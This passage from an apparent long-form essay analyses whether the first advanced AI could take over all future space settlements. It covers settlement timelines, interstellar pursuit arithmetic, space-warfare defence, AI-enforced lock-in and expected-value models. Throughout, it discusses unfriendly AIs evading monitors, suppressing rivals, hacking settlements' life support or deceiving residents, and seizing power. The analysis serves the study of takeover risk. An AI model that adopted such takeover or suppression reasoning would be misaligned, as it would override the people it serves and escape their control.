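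A tolerant AI might also lose its lead to less tolerant ones. Mohseni models a population of AIs that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose friendly versions leave 10 per cent of their resources to people and unfriendly versions leave nothing. If monitors catch 20 per cent of the unfriendly versions and confiscate 40 per cent of their resources, the average penalty is 8 per cent, which is less than the friendly versions give up, so the unfriendly versions spread. Catching 30 per cent would raise the average penalty to 12 per cent and stop them. Even an AI built to tolerate others might therefore have to suppress some of them to survive.

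## Whether settlements could exist, and be out of reach, in time

The argument that the first advanced AI would decide the outcome everywhere assumes, as its fourth premise, that no settlers will already be out of the AI's reach when it appears. Such settlers would not have to rely on its tolerance. For the premise to fail, people would have to found a settlement before anyone built the AI, in a place where it could not follow.

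### Settlement plans in late 2026

As SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in June, AP's *Blast off* (2026) pointed out that no one could yet take a person to Mars.

SpaceX hopes to do it with Starship, a huge reusable rocket. Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September and released some satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026) reports that the rocket still has to demonstrate several major abilities before it can fly full missions to the Moon or Mars.

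In February, Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the city might take less than ten years, "whereas Mars would take 20+ years".

Musk's dates for reaching Mars tend to slip. In 2016 he suggested a landing by 2018, then moved it to 2022, and in 2025 he was aiming to send five uncrewed Starships in 2026, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reports that he now hopes for a first landing, also uncrewed, in five or six years.

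SpaceX's schedule for landing on the Moon has slipped too. In February, Reuters reported a target of March 2027 for landing a Starship there without a crew. *马斯克：SpaceX有望2028年实现无人登月* (胡, 2026) reports that by December Musk was talking about 2028, with a good chance of landing people by the end of that year. NASA also wants astronauts on the Moon in 2028. It will choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin after testing both, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*.

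### From a landing to a settlement

Estimates of how many people a self-sustaining settlement would need vary enormously, mainly because researchers mean different things by survival.

*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) simulated colonies with starting populations of 10 to 170 over 28 years. It counted a colony as stable if its population stayed at ten or more, or quickly recovered to that level. Ten was the minimum because a colony always needs people to look after air, water, food and waste, each of which takes two skills, and to deal with accidents. The study looked for the smallest workable starting group among those below 50. But its simulated colonists had plenty of resources, and there was no real colony to check the results against. The model therefore addresses whether a small crew can keep working together, but leaves open the much harder question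 of whether the crew could manage without Earth.

Musk's figure of a million people is at the other extreme. Part of his pay at SpaceX depends on a Martian colony of at least that size. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Gottlieb (2023) cites earlier work by Cannon and Britt that building a colony able to feed a million people would take at least a hundred years. To survive if the ships stopped coming, the colony would also have to make other essentials, such as the chips for its air pumps.

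Travel to other stars is further off. Any such mission takes a great deal of energy, so *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) extrapolated from more than 25 years of data on how much energy people use. It found that humanity would be ready only in the distant future.

| Milestone | Estimated date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First Starship landing on Mars, without a crew | 2031 or 2032 | Musk |
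| Self-growing city on the Moon | Before 2036 | Musk |
| Self-growing city on Mars | 2046 or later | Musk |
| Martian colony that can feed a million people | 2130s or later | Gottlieb's century, counted from the first landing |
| First interstellar mission | 2248 | Median Metaculus forecast cited by Stone |

### AI will probably come first

AI is moving on a much shorter timescale, and is already taking over some of its own development. Davidson forecasts about four years between AI that can do a fifth of human work, by value, and AI that is significantly superhuman. Even Musk, who has more reason than most to be hopeful about Mars, talks as though AI were ahead. 胡 describes an interview in which Musk said AI is already improving itself in ever shorter cycles and will be several orders of magnitude smarter than all of humanity combined.

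Musk also has an AI business to promote, and his predictions about AI may be as unreliable as his predictions about rockets. But even if advanced AI took 50 years longer than he and Davidson expect, it would still arrive before the date Gottlieb estimates for the million-person colony, and more than a century before the first interstellar mission.

Settlements would be more likely to come before superintelligence if people deliberately held AI back. An enforced ban on superintelligence, like the one Katzke and Futerman favour, might last a century or two while rockets kept improving. Anyone who supports such a ban should therefore be less confident of the fourth premise.

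AI could also speed up settlement by designing better rockets and running factories on Mars, but this probably wouldn't help settlers get away first. Earth and Mars are well placed for a six-month trip only about once every two years, so Davidson's four years would include about two chances to leave. Two fleets could carry the beginnings of a settlement, but hardly a complete industrial economy.

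If AI comes first, the AI that already exists will carry out or supervise the settling. Musk planned to fill the ships on the 2026 flights to Mars with robots made by Tesla, his car company, and later expeditions are likely to depend on AI even more. Under a friendly singleton, settlers might live much as they pleased, but a copy of the AI would probably travel with them. Under an unfriendly one, there might be no human settlers, only machines spreading the AI's goals.

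In a multipolar world, rival powers might each send out their own AI, and their settlements could be independent of one another. The fourth premise therefore establishes little on its own, because even if AI comes first, the number of settlements can still matter if no single AI has a decisive lead.

### Pursuit within the solar system

Even if a Martian city were built before the first advanced AI, the AI might still be able to reach it. SpaceX's *Mars & Beyond* puts Mars at an average of 225 million kilometres from Earth, about six months away by Starship. An AI using the same rockets might have to wait up to two years for the planets to line up. A machine that could travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light would cover that distance in 21 hours and reach Neptune, the outermost planet, in about 17 days.

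Distance alone does not put any settlement in the solar system out of reach, however early its founders leave. A fifty-year-old city might be better able to defend itself than a new one, but its safety would come from its defences rather than from distance.

### The arithmetic of pursuit between stars

Settlers bound for another star could at least be a long way off when the AI appeared. Suppose they leave Earth at speed *v*₁, and pursuers leave *T* years later at a higher speed *v*₂. By then the settlers have a lead of *v*₁*T*. The gap closes at *v*₂ − *v*₁, so the pursuers catch up after

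*v*₁*T*/(*v*₂ − *v*₁)

years. With speeds written as fractions of the speed of light, *c*, the distances come out in light years.

Settlers travelling at 0.1*c* with a head start of 100 years would be 10 light years away when pursuers set off at 0.9*c*. The gap would close at 0.8*c*, so the chase would last 12.5 years.

Settlers travelling at 0.9*c* with a one-year head start would be caught 10 years after pursuers set out at 0.99*c*. The settlers would start 0.9 light years ahead, and the pursuers would gain 0.09 light years on them each year.

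Subtracting one speed from another is correct here, even so close to the speed of light, because all the times and distances are measured from Earth. The pursuers would overtake the second group of settlers 11 years after it left, as measured on Earth, but clocks on the settlers' ships would run slow and show less than five years. The settlers would also get little warning, because light from the pursuers' launch would take nine years to catch up with them and the pursuers would arrive a year later.

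In both examples, the settlers could reach the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, before anyone caught them. But once they stopped, they would no longer be adding to the distance, and the pursuers would approach at full speed. If the star is *D* light years from Earth, the time between the settlers' arrival and the pursuers' is

*T* − *D*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂)

| Settlers' speed | Head start | Pursuers' speed | Length of chase if nobody stops | Distance from Earth when caught | Time alone at Proxima Centauri |
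|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 100 years | 0.9*c* | 12.5 years | 11.25 light years | 62 years |
| 0.9*c* | 1 year | 0.99*c* | 10 years | 9.9 light years | 7 months |

If the pursuers are faster, the settlers can never have more time alone than their original head start, and choosing a more distant star reduces that time. Each extra light year shortens the lead by almost nine years for the slow settlers and by only about 37 days for the fast settlers, who start with a smaller lead.

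Keeping their destination secret might help settlers for a while. But only about ten star systems lie within ten light years of Earth, and a pursuer with plenty of energy could send a probe to each.

Settlers could instead keep moving from star to star, but building each new ship would take time. A group that flew 10 light years at 0.9*c* and then spent 20 years preparing for the next flight would average only 0.32*c*. Probes launched from home at 0.5*c*, the slowest speed that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, would gain on them. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* pictured the survivors of a disaster that spreads at the speed of light as a thin shell of travellers moving outwards just ahead of it, who could never safely settle.

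### Escape through cosmic expansion

The expansion of the universe could eventually make settlers permanently safe. But they would have to go to galaxies far beyond the Local Group.

According to Ord, light that leaves Earth today can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away. A ship that kept up 0.9*c* relative to the galaxies it passed could reach those within about 14.9 billion light years, or 90 per cent of that distance. At 0.99*c* it could reach those within 16.3 billion. Pursuers travelling at 0.99*c* could therefore reach every galaxy that settlers travelling at 0.9*c* could, unless the settlers had a head start of more than one and a half billion years.

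If the settlers and their pursuers could travel equally fast, any head start would in principle be enough for the settlers to get out of reach. But a one-year head start would put only the last light year or so of the settlers' range beyond the pursuers, so the settlers would have to travel for billions of years and stop at almost exactly the right place.

An AI that could transmit itself at the speed of light would be harder to escape than one that had to travel by ship. To get away from it, settlers with a century's head start would need to travel only about six billionths slower than light. Reaching that speed would take more energy per kilogram of ship than the whole world now uses in a year. A transmitted AI would need a receiver where the settlers live, so they might find it easier not to build one.

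Travelling in opposite directions sounds like a better plan. One commenter on the same essay suggested that two fleets leaving Earth this way would separate at nearly twice the speed of light, so that no disaster could ever spread from one to the other. Another commenter corrected this. Seen from Earth, the gap between two ships that each travel at 0.7*c* does grow at 1.4*c*, but passengers on one ship would measure the other's speed as

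(0.7 + 0.7)/(1 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.94

times the speed of light. A light signal from one ship would therefore still catch the other if space were not expanding.

The expansion of the universe changes this over very long periods. Suppose the fleets settle in galaxies that are now 9 billion light years from Earth on opposite sides of the sky. Those galaxies are now 18 billion light years apart. Even a signal sent today from one would never reach the other, because the limit is 16.5 billion light years. If the settlers in one galaxy built an unfriendly AI, it could never harm the settlers in the other.

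The commenter who made the correction had asked an AI chatbot when cosmic expansion would separate the two ships for good, and got an answer of about 20 billion years. The figure depends on how fast the ships travel and whether they stop, but Ord's limits also imply a wait of billions of years. Until then, an AI that arose on one ship could threaten the other.

Both fleets would also remain exposed to Earth, which is closer to each of them than they are to each other. A signal sent by an AI on Earth to either galaxy at any time in roughly the next ten billion years would eventually arrive. If dark energy weakened enough for the universe's expansion to stop accelerating, the fleets might not stay out of each other's reach permanently.

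### Leaving early or leaving fast

Settlers who wanted to use distance to escape a later AI would therefore have to leave very early and travel very fast, and these requirements conflict.

Early ships are slow. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) discusses the risk that a better probe launched later will overtake any probe launched soon. Suppose the best available speed rises by 2 per cent a year. If the trip would take 200 years today, waiting a year shortens it by about four, so the ship arrives about three years sooner. Waiting stops helping once the trip would take about 50 years, because another year's delay then saves only a year of travel. The calculation changes near the speed of light, where ships have little room to get faster.

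Explorers have a reason to delay leaving if a faster ship built later could overtake theirs. People who are afraid of an AI can't wait as long, because the AI might be built before they leave. But if they leave now in the best ship they can build, the AI will probably be able to build a much faster one.

Getting a 1,000-tonne ship to 0.1*c* would take about ten months of the world's present energy use, and getting it to 0.9*c* would take about 200 years' worth, even without counting losses or the fuel needed to slow down. A complete Dyson swarm could collect the larger amount in less than a thousandth of a second, but anyone able to build a swarm would almost certainly already have very capable AI. The settlers' best chance might be a period when AI could run industry on that scale but no AI yet had the means, or the wish, to chase them.

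## Whether distant settlements could be attacked, defended or governed from one centre

The argument that the first advanced AI would rule everywhere assumes, as its third premise, that the AI could reach and defeat every settlement. Even if it could reach them all, whether it could defeat them depends largely on whether space is *defence-dominant*, meaning that defending takes fewer resources than attacking, or *offence-dominant*, meaning the reverse.

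Whether a settlement can be defended also depends on what the attacker wants. An AI that wants the settlement's resources has to capture them in usable condition without using up too many of its own, while one that only wants to stop the settlers from building a rival can wreck the place and leave. Defences that make conquest unprofitable could therefore still be too weak to keep the settlers alive.

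### Settlers without an advanced AI

A settlement without an advanced AI of its own would probably lose to an advanced AI in the same solar system, perhaps without a battle. The AI might take over the computers that run the air supply, or trick a resident into letting it in. Settlers who cut off all communication, as Rendall suggests some would, could still be killed by a projectile. *Colder Wars* lists asteroids big enough to shatter a planet among the weapons of a war in space. A fast projectile could be far smaller, since one kilogram moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT.

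Settlers around another star would be harder to reach, but they might not notice a small self-copying probe, like the 30-gram machines Armstrong and Sandberg imagine, landing on one of their asteroids. If the number of probes doubled every year, the settlers would have to hunt down 32 if they discovered them after five years, and about a billion after 30. An intelligent swarm could also change its tactics whenever the settlers found a way to fight it.

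Most arguments that defence is strong depend on the defenders being able to think and build about as fast as the attacker, so these arguments apply only to settlements with an AI comparable to the attacker's.

### A war between equals

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the most detailed of these arguments in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagines two civilisations that each control a galaxy and have invented everything physics allows. They are 2.5 million light years apart, about the distance between the Milky Way and Andromeda.

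The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser powered by swarms of solar collectors. The target would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than light. Millidge supposes that a galaxy's stars together could deliver about 10³⁵ watts to one spot. Tearing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would need about a thousandth of a second. Millidge gives the time as 10 microseconds, but the error makes no practical difference.

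Aiming the beam is difficult because the attacker sees a target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway. But a space habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere by then, and a beam wide enough to cover all the possibilities would only warm the habitat slightly.

Projectiles can steer towards a moving habitat as they get closer, but they travel slower than light, so the defenders have time to respond. The defenders can make a projectile miss without destroying it, by pushing it slightly sideways with lasers they would probably own for other reasons. The attacker could split each projectile into many small ones that swerve at random, but these would eventually run out of fuel, while lasers powered by a star could keep firing.

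Invasion ships have to slow down on arrival, which takes fuel and makes them glow brightly for thousands of years. They would then face an enemy that already owned all the local factories and raw materials. Millidge therefore expects an attacker to bombard the other galaxy for millions of years before slipping in self-replicating probes. Probes that established themselves could build lasers there and aim them using much more recent information than the attacker would have in its own galaxy.

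The best defence is to spread out. Defenders could take the hydrogen out of their stars and use it to fuel billions of wandering habitats, with spare factories hidden in obscure orbits. Wiblin's *War in space* (2026), which retells the argument, describes an attack on such a civilisation as "like trying to punch holes in a fog". However, spreading out wastes some energy, and a mind whose parts are far apart thinks more slowly because signals take longer to cross it.

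Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit towards defence. But a single company runs Starlink, which makes it a modest example of how machines can be spread out while authority over them stays central. A singleton could protect itself in the same way.

Millidge concludes that conquering a galaxy whose inhabitants had prepared for an attack would use more resources than it gained. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would make more of them by staying at home. Conquest could still be worthwhile if the attackers hated their victims or if the victims had not yet spread out.

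If he is right, a leading AI would also have less reason to suppress rivals. A settlement with strong defences would be harder to attack, and the leader's own defences would reduce the harm the settlement's AI could do to it. But the leader would have to be confident that its own defences would hold.

### Checking the physics

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, makes nine objections to this argument but still thinks its conclusion is probably right. The most important objection is that laser beams spread out. The radius of the spot a beam makes is

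*r* = 1.22*λL*/*D*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *L* is the distance to the target, and *D* is the width of the laser or array of lasers. Suppose the wavelength is a thousandth of a millimetre and the attacker wants a spot 300 kilometres in radius at a distance of 2.5 million light years. The array would have to be about 96 million kilometres wide, nearly two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

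Millidge's arrays, which are thousands of kilometres wide, are therefore much too small to attack other galaxies. But the critique's minimum width of 10¹⁴ metres is about a thousand times what the formula requires. A Dyson swarm would be wide enough, although keeping all its lasers in phase would be extraordinarily difficult. For a target ten light years away, an array about 400 kilometres wide would be enough. The spreading of light therefore protects other galaxies much better than it protects neighbouring stars.

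The critique also doubts that deflecting projectiles would take little energy. In its example, defenders have about 4,000 seconds to deflect a billion-kilogram projectile that is one light-hour away and moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Pushing it 100 kilometres off course would take about 10²⁰ joules, though that is only about a millionth of the energy needed to launch it.

In fact, defenders who first saw the projectile at that distance would have much less time, because it follows close behind the light that reveals it. When they saw it, it would be only about 400 seconds away, and a laser fired at once would reach it with about 210 seconds left. The push would have to be nearly 20 times as strong, but would still take less than a ten-thousandth of the energy used to launch the projectile.

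However, the defenders would need to have that energy ready. Delivering it in 210 seconds would take about half a million times the power humanity uses today. A complete Dyson swarm could easily supply that much power, but a small town could not.

Two of the critique's other objections are weaker. It says that a galaxy's lasers couldn't coordinate during a battle, but Millidge has the attacker plan its strikes long in advance. It also says that scattered habitats give off as much heat as concentrated ones. Millidge accepts that they would glow, but light that left them millions of years ago doesn't show where they are now. The critique is right, though, that a black hole would make a poor shield, because its gravity bends light into the region behind it.

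Its most useful objection here is that Millidge assumes the two sides are equal. The first advanced AI and the first settlements probably would not be equal.

### Closer targets

Defenders also lose much of their advantage when the enemy is nearby. The table compares attacks launched from Earth, assuming that the defenders see the launch and that the projectile reaches full speed almost immediately. The last column shows how far a habitat would drift, ignoring gravity, if it changed its speed by one metre per second just after the attacker last observed it.

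| Target | Warning of a projectile at 0.9*c* | Warning of a projectile at 0.99*c* | Time from the laser operator's last view to impact | Habitat's drift in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, at its average distance | 83 seconds | 8 seconds | 25 minutes | 1.5 km |
| Proxima Centauri | 172 days | 16 days | 8.5 years | 270,000 km |
| Andromeda | 278,000 years | 25,000 years | 5 million years | 160 billion km |

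A target that changes speed by a metre per second can dodge a laser fired from another star, but not one fired from a neighbouring planet. A city on Mars couldn't dodge at all. Millidge thinks defenders would have only a small advantage in a war between neighbouring stars, even if they took all the precautions he suggests. Wiblin adds that Earth, Mars and a Dyson swarm around the Sun would be easy targets for a mature civilisation.

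According to *Colder Wars*, a first strike was tempting early in the Cold War because an attack could come from many places at once, each blow was devastating, and nobody could block the attack or see it coming in time to respond. The same conditions would largely apply to an attack on a Martian city, but not to one on a billion wandering habitats.

Settlers could try to deter an attack by hiding ships among distant comets, ready to ram the attacker's home after a first strike. Deterrence would work only if the attacker had something to lose and the settlers knew who had attacked them, which might not be obvious if the weapon was a rock from deep space.

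The third premise is therefore strongest for the settlements people are likely to build first, which will be close to Earth and unable to move. It is much weaker for a mature civilisation around another star if it has its own AI and has already spread out, and weakest for one in another galaxy.

### Weapons nobody can stop

All this assumes that some defence is possible, but there may be none against vacuum collapse, one of the dangers on Stone's list. In an online discussion of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one participant put the chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum collapse at around 40 per cent, but still thought that space warfare probably favoured defenders. When another participant said these views were contradictory, the first replied that the defenders' advantage applies to fights over resources, and that vacuum collapse doesn't win anyone resources.

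An AI that wanted to rule would have little use for a weapon that would also destroy the AI, but it would have a strong reason to control anyone else who might build one. A weak settlement that already had the weapon could threaten to use it if attacked, just as a small country with nuclear bombs can deter a large one.

Threatening to use such a weapon if attacked might keep the peace between two rivals. But among a million settlements, it is much more likely that one would carry out the threat by mistake or use the weapon without being attacked. Such weapons would therefore strengthen Stone's case for an authority that spreads with the settlers or ahead of them.

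### Rivals that only want to grow

In a talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), Carlsmith asks whether good values would survive unlimited competition. One hopeful answer is Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*: roughly, that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. They could gather resources as ruthlessly as an AI whose goal was to make paperclips, then use them for something better.

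Carlsmith worries that this would fail against what he calls "locusts", agents that want to consume resources as fast as possible for no further purpose. Locusts might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Anyone who wanted to use that galaxy couldn't match their speed without burning it too. Hanson's settlers also waste resources by racing, but many of them might welcome an agreement to slow down, which locusts would have no reason to accept.

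Strong defences would limit the damage, because locusts couldn't take what others already held. Carlsmith says he is surprised by how confident people often are that space warfare favours the defender. If they are wrong, everyone else might have to build ever larger arsenals to keep up with rivals who love weapons. He thinks the best futures would probably require someone to restrict this kind of competition, though he finds the power needed to do so frightening.

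One reader of the talk put the chance that space is defence-dominant at perhaps 80 per cent, and concluded that letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. If a future without locusts is worth 100, the expected value with them is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. This assumes that locusts take nothing when defence is strong, but they could still reach unclaimed galaxies first. If they got a tenth of the total that way, the expected value would be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72.

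The reader argued that places in space are far apart and hard to reach, so whoever arrives first can protect them with a small fraction of their resources. But the reader also raised a serious doubt, which is that the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge attacks. In that case, staying safe would mean giving up much of what made the resources valuable. The 80 per cent figure is an informed guess that nobody has a good way to test.

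### Ruling without a capital

An AI that conquered every settlement would still have to govern them. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so an AI that sent a question from one side to the other might wait 200,000 years for an answer. Delays that long would make it impossible to run the galaxy by sending orders from a capital.

But under Bostrom's definition, copies of an AI in different star systems could form a singleton without a central authority if they acted as a single agent. To do so, they would need the same goals, rules for settling disputes locally, and a way to find and correct errors.

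Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could preserve goals for a very long time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything people can.) William MacAskill summarises their method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A ruler writes a constitution, builds an AI whose goal is to enforce it, and gives that AI control of the police and the army. The ruler also stores copies of the AI in many places. As the working AIs learn and change, fresh copies of the original check that their goals have stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution.

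*What is lock-in?* describes how Riedel connects lock-in to the idea of a singleton. If a single AI rules and its values never change, those values are locked in. If it rules all life that began on Earth, the lock-in is global.

The method suits widely separated settlements because each can have its own enforcer and its own stored originals. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of developing a fault in a given century. If a million settlements had one copy each, about 10,000 would go wrong. If each had three copies that voted and replaced any copy that was outvoted, about 300 would go wrong. With eleven copies each, the chance of even one settlement going wrong that century would be about 1 in 2,000.

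These figures don't apply to faults that all the copies share. If the original misunderstood the constitution, a thousand copies would repeat the mistake. One clever argument or computer virus might also corrupt all of them.

New situations could also cause trouble. An original stored before anyone could merge two minds might not know whether the merged mind should get one vote or two. Someone would have to teach it about merging, and what it learned might change its judgement. If copies in different star systems learned different things, they might apply the same words differently.

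Copies of an AI can conflict even if their goals are identical. If every copy wants to protect "my settlement", two copies may fight over the same asteroid. To prevent this, a constitution would have to refer to everyone's interests and specify in advance who gets the asteroid.

### Drift and rebellion

Carlsmith is unsure whether anyone could prevent drift forever, because natural selection can operate in many parts of a society at once. An agent that begins by wanting power to do good may come to want power for its own sake, and this might help it spread. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly objects that if several long-lasting institutions had conflicting values, natural selection might still act on them, and some might choose to create successors unlike themselves.

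Selection can work on tiny differences if it has enough time. Suppose one settlement in a million drifts away from the constitution, and its descendants multiply 1 per cent faster in each generation than the loyal settlements. The descendants would equal the loyal settlements in number after about 1,400 generations. If settlements took a century to found new ones, that would be 140,000 years, not much longer than light takes to cross the galaxy.

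But the rebels could do this only while there were unclaimed stars to settle. After that, they would have to conquer others to grow, and would probably fail if defence was strong.

If star systems were easy to defend, the singleton's loyal settlements couldn't easily retake one that had drifted, so they would have to prevent drift from inside each system, perhaps with the voting copies described above. If attack were easier than defence, loyal neighbours could overpower a rebel, unless it went undetected and overpowered them first.

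The singleton could also try to make sure nobody wanted to rebel. MacAskill expects people will be able to choose the preferences of the AIs they create, and perhaps eventually of their children. A ruler with that power might create only loyal subjects, and so not need to spy on them. This method would work well across interstellar distances because it requires no further orders, but it could also preserve a terrible regime whose victims did not want to escape.

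### What strong defences would make permanent

If star systems are very hard to conquer, whoever gets one first may keep it indefinitely. MacAskill argues that the first division of the stars could therefore shape the whole future. If settlers could keep whatever they found, those who were most powerful when settlement began would stay powerful. If governments auctioned the stars, the richest bidders would gain a permanent advantage. Owners could later trade stars or give them away, but the resulting distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

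Strong defences would therefore tend to preserve whatever arrangement existed when settlement began, whether that was one ruler or many. If a singleton formed before anyone left the solar system, it could put its own copies in charge of every star, and no outsider could dislodge them. If several independent powers left at about the same time, perhaps none could ever unite the rest by force. They could still merge by agreement, or sign treaties enforced by AIs that each side had inspected.

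A ruler might not need permanent control from the start. MacAskill describes what he calls *lock-in escape velocity*, in which a government secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. This works only if the risk of losing power keeps falling from one stage to the next. At a constant risk of 10 per cent per stage, the government would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved at every stage, the government would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

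If attack is easier than defence in space, many independent powers are unlikely to coexist for long. Each would be at risk from its neighbours and might gain a great deal by striking first. They could fight until only one was left, or agree to let a shared AI control all their weapons, which might itself amount to a singleton.

The balance may also differ with scale. Millidge expects short wars between groups that reach the same galaxy at about the same time, followed by a long peace between galaxies. That could leave one ruler in each galaxy and a very large number overall. But if they were all copies of one AI from Earth, the universe might be as uniform as if it were governed from one centre, at least until the copies diverged.

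## How dispersal changes expected value under different assumptions

Spreading civilisation over many independent settlements could leave the expected value of the future unchanged, nearly double it or reduce it almost to zero. The result depends largely on what happens when one settlement has a friendly AI and another has an unfriendly one. A simple model with invented figures illustrates this.

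### A model with equal settlements

Suppose civilisation has *n* settlements, each in a region with an equal share of all the resources within reach. Each settlement builds an advanced AI that has a chance *p* = 0.5 of being friendly, independently of the others. A region that ends up under a friendly AI is worth 1/*n*, so the most that all the regions can be worth together is 1. A region that ends up under an unfriendly AI is worth nothing.

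Consider four ways the AIs might affect one another:

- **Takeover:** the first advanced AI, friendly or not, takes every region.
- **Insulation:** each AI keeps its own region and can't affect the others.
- **Ruin:** one unfriendly AI anywhere ruins every region.
- **Rescue:** one friendly AI anywhere saves every region.

| | Formula for expected value | One settlement | Ten settlements | Chance of losing everything with ten |
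|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | *p* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Insulation | *p* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Ruin | *p*ⁿ | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Rescue | 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The five-premise argument predicts takeover, which makes the number of settlements irrelevant. The number is also irrelevant to expected value under insulation, where there is no singleton. With ten regions, each contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, for a total of 0.5. The chances of losing everything and of keeping everything both fall from a half to 1 in 1,024.

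Proving that no AI could rule everywhere would therefore not show that dispersal raises expected value. The result holds even if the regions are unequal or their outcomes depend on one another. If all ten settlements bought the same AI, they would succeed or fail together, and the expected value would still be 0.5.

In a chapter on whether to colonise space, Gottlieb describes the usual case for settling as a hope of creating "catastrophe independent pockets" of humanity. In the model, such pockets make it very likely that something survives, but they don't increase the average amount that survives.

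### Who wins, and who builds carefully

Most real conflicts would fall between certain ruin and certain rescue. Suppose the AIs fight until one of them controls everything, and each settlement is equally likely to produce the winner. If three of the ten settlements have friendly AIs, the chance of a friendly winner is 30 per cent. Averaged over all possible numbers of friendly AIs, the expected value is again 0.5.

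Dispersal helps only if friendly AIs win more than their share. With ten settlements, the expected value is about 0.65 if a friendly AI is twice as likely to win as an unfriendly one, and about 0.35 if it is half as likely.

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) sees no reason why those with correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. Friendly AIs would want broadly similar things and could form an alliance, while unfriendly AIs might want incompatible things and also fight one another. But a friendly AI has people to protect, and an enemy could take them hostage. The balance between attack and defence also matters, because strong defences would move the outcome towards insulation.

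Rivals might also trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical case in which one group would be content with a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia and another wants as many happy lives as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second could take every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

An unfriendly AI with modest aims might make a similar bargain. Suppose there are two settlements, and whenever their AIs differ, trade lets the friendly one achieve 0.9 instead of 0.5. The expected value is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. But settlements must be in contact to trade, which might also expose them to threats or conquest.

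Dispersal could also change *p*. If a race between ten insulated settlements lowered every AI's chance of being friendly to 0.4, the expected value would fall to 0.4. If the chances differed between settlements, the expected value would be their average, weighted by the share of resources each settlement controlled. One careless outpost with a thousandth of the resources would hardly affect the expected value under insulation, but it could destroy everything under ruin.

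Under ruin, a good future requires every AI to be friendly. Even if each AI were 90 per cent likely to be friendly, ten settlements would have only a 35 per cent chance of a good future. An even chance would require each AI to be about 93 per cent likely to be friendly. Under rescue, where one friendly AI is enough, the same even chance would require only about 7 per cent.

People who are optimistic about AI therefore have more to lose from dispersal, and pessimists have more to gain. If *p* is 0.9, going from one settlement to ten lowers expected value by 0.55 under ruin and raises it by only 0.1 under rescue. If *p* is 0.1, the same change lowers it by 0.1 under ruin and raises it by 0.55 under rescue.

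The model also assumes that every friendly region achieves its full potential, which MacAskill thinks is unlikely. In his illustration, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, but if it does, the future is only 10 per cent as good as it could be. That gives an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising the 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe, since either change would bring the expected value to 0.1.

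On those figures, a small change in how well friendly regions turn out could matter as much as a large change in *p*. Several independent societies might discover better ways to live than a single society would, but a race for unclaimed stars could cancel that gain.

### If takeover is possible but not certain

Few people are sure that one AI would take everything, or sure that none could. Let *s* be the chance of a takeover. Then

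expected value = *sp* + (1 − *s*)*W*

where *W* is the expected value if no takeover happens. Suppose *s* is 0.6. With ten settlements, the expected value is 0.5 if the alternative to takeover is insulation, about 0.3 if it is ruin, and about 0.7 if it is rescue. The number of settlements has 40 per cent of the effect it would have if takeover were impossible.

The possibility of takeover also limits the safety that insulated settlements can provide. The chance of losing everything is now 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 0.3. Adding a thousand more settlements would hardly reduce it, because nearly all the risk comes from an unfriendly AI taking over every settlement.

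Someone might also be unsure what would happen if nobody takes over. Suppose they give insulation a 50 per cent chance, ruin 30 per cent and rescue 20 per cent. Going from one settlement to ten then lowers the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.48. If the chances of ruin and rescue are swapped, the expected value rises to about 0.52 instead. People can therefore disagree about whether dispersal is good or bad while agreeing that it makes only a small difference.

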